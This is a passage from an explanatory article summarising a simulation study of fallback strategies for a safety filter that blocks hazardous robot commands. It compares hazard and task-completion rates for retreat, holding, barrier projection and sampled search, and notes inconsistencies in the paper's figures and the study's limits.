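| Holding | 3.6–4.7% | 13.7–14.6% | 20.6–22.0% |
| Retreat | 1.6–2.1% | 42.7–44.3% | 1.7–2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 10.9–15.6% | 43.8–46.9% | 1.6–1.9% |
| Sampled search | 16.4–35.9% | 39.1–51.6% | 3.4–4.0% |

Retreat reduced hazards the most and had little effect on the task. Barrier projection and sampled search left far more hazards, and with one rule sampled search did worse than no filter. Cao and colleagues explain that these two methods change the command as little as possible, so the object stays near the edge of the forbidden area. Holding was not measurably safer than retreat and completed about a third as many tasks. The filter blocked about a fifth of the commands under holding, probably because the model kept commanding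 the same movement.

The paper's figures for the size of the benefit don't quite agree. The text gives a reduction of about 0.20 for retreat, from an unfiltered hazard rate of 0.269, but the rates in the table imply about 0.25. The text's reductions for retreat and barrier projection would fit an unfiltered rate of about 0.21. Retreat removes roughly nine tenths of the hazards or more with either unfiltered rate. The discrepancy matters more for barrier projection, whose benefit was not statistically significant under two of the three rules.

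The filter's method of detecting danger also mattered. Cao and colleagues tested a monitor that reacted only when the object touched something, although two thirds of the hazards in that test involved no contact. The monitor blocked 9.7% of commands without changing the hazard rate. It caused 17 runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, and rescued only two.

The advantage of retreat over the other fallbacks varied between tests. With a second model that carried a bowl, the unfiltered hazard rate was 9.4%. Retreat reduced it to between 3.1% and 6.2%, while the other three fallbacks, tested under only one rule, left it unchanged. When the battery's position changed from run to run, the unfiltered rate was 11.5%. Under one rule, retreat reduced it to 0.5%, holding to 2.1%, and sampled search to 2.6%.

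Cao and colleagues ran these tests only in simulation and measured distances instead of electrical short circuits. The filter normally received the exact positions and shapes of the object and terminals. When they added a typical error of 10 mm to the object's size, the hazard rate with retreat rose from 1.6% to 12.0% under one rule. An error in size raised the hazard rate more than a larger error in the terminals' positions did, because underestimating the object's size makes every distance look too large.

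The experiment also involved a blocked command rather than a missing perception output, so the filter still had the information it needed to choose a safe direction. A taxi whose detector has stopped working may lack that information, and reversing could bring it closer to someone behind it. Engineers would therefore have to compare holding and retreating using only the information still available after the failure.
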